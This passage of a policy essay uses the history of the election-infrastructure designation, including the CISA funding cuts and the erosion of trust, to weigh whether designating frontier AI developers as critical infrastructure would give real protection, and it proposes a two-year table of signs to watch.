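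In an April 2026 survey described by the Brennan Center (2026), 75% of local election officials said their state or local governments had provided no extra resources to make up for the cuts. Congress told CISA that month to continue the centre's work. By September the agency had paid the centre none of the more than $39.6 million available, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026).

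Trust fell along with funding. Parks found that officials of both parties were withholding security information from the federal government because they feared it would use the information against them. Matt Crane, a former Republican county clerk who leads Colorado's association of local election officials, was discouraging counties from sharing.

### What elections can show about AI

The elections case suggests that designation can have practical effects. Many of the intended beneficiaries opposed it, but within three years it had led to a working information centre, national exercises and better relationships. The case also suggests that the label does not sustain these benefits, because the services shrank while election offices were still designated as critical infrastructure. An AI developer can therefore expect help to last only as long as the government is willing to provide and fund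 it.

The trust problem also applies to frontier AI. Election officials stopped sharing information when they came to see the lead department as a political opponent. Anthropic has already been in a public fight with the Pentagon, and any developer could fall out with a later administration. As a precaution, developers could fund their own information-sharing centre, so that a cut in federal money would not necessarily close it. They are rich enough to do so, and the space industry set up its own centre, the Space ISAC, without a designation.

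Other lessons from election offices don't transfer to frontier AI. Many election offices have few technical staff and gain far more from a free scan than OpenAI would. Offices in different counties don't compete, so they have less reason than AI companies to hide weaknesses from each other. Their main security aims are to keep voting running and stop anyone from altering records, so their experience offers almost no evidence about protecting secret files from a foreign intelligence service. It also can't show whether designation entrenches incumbents, because county election offices have no start-up competitors.

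### Signs to look for within two years

An observer should record conditions on the day of any designation, then look for the signs below over the next two years. The numbers are suggestions and assume a small group of frontier developers.

| Sign | Evidence of real protection | Evidence for a critic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Funded staff | A named office with its own budget and at least 20 filled posts | Officials handle AI alongside other work (symbolism) |
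| Tested defences | Outside teams have attempted a mock theft at every covered developer, and repeat attempts do worse | No tests, or companies choose their own testers (symbolism) |
| Warnings | News of an attack on one lab usually reaches the others within a day | Warnings take weeks or arrive after press reports (symbolism) |
| Enforceable duties | A law or contract sets minimum measures, and someone has checked them | Only voluntary guidance (symbolism) |
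| Smaller firms | At least one new developer has joined and receives the same help | The original companies hold every seat and draft the standards (entrenchment) |
| Public money | Any qualified developer can apply on published terms | One troubled developer gets a special loan or guarantee (entrenchment) |
| Critics | Published rules protect lawful speech, and an audit finds that agencies follow them | Shared reports name peaceful protesters (surveillance) |

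The mock thefts are more informative than a lack of known thefts, which should not count as a sign of success because a theft can go unnoticed. If a team gets a decoy file out in four days in the first year but still fails after three months of trying in the second, security has probably improved.

Training a frontier model is expensive, so new developers may be rare whatever the government does, and their scarcity alone would not show that designation entrenches incumbents. Comparing a newcomer's security bill with its training bill would help. A lab that spends $2 billion on training and $50 million on required security is paying 2.5% extra, which is unlikely to keep others out. If the security bill were closer to half the training bill, the entrenchment argument would be much stronger.

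Outsiders couldn't see most of these signs if the councils met in private and published nothing. The designation should require the lead agency to publish yearly counts of staff, tests, warnings and covered companies, without saying which lab failed which test.

Two years may still be too short to judge whether the benefits of designation will last. In January 2019 election systems had a funded centre, growing membership and a coordinating council, and an observer could reasonably have sided with supporters of designation, but the cuts came six years later. The observer should therefore also check who pays for the AI office and the information centre, and whether that money would continue under a president who disliked the companies.
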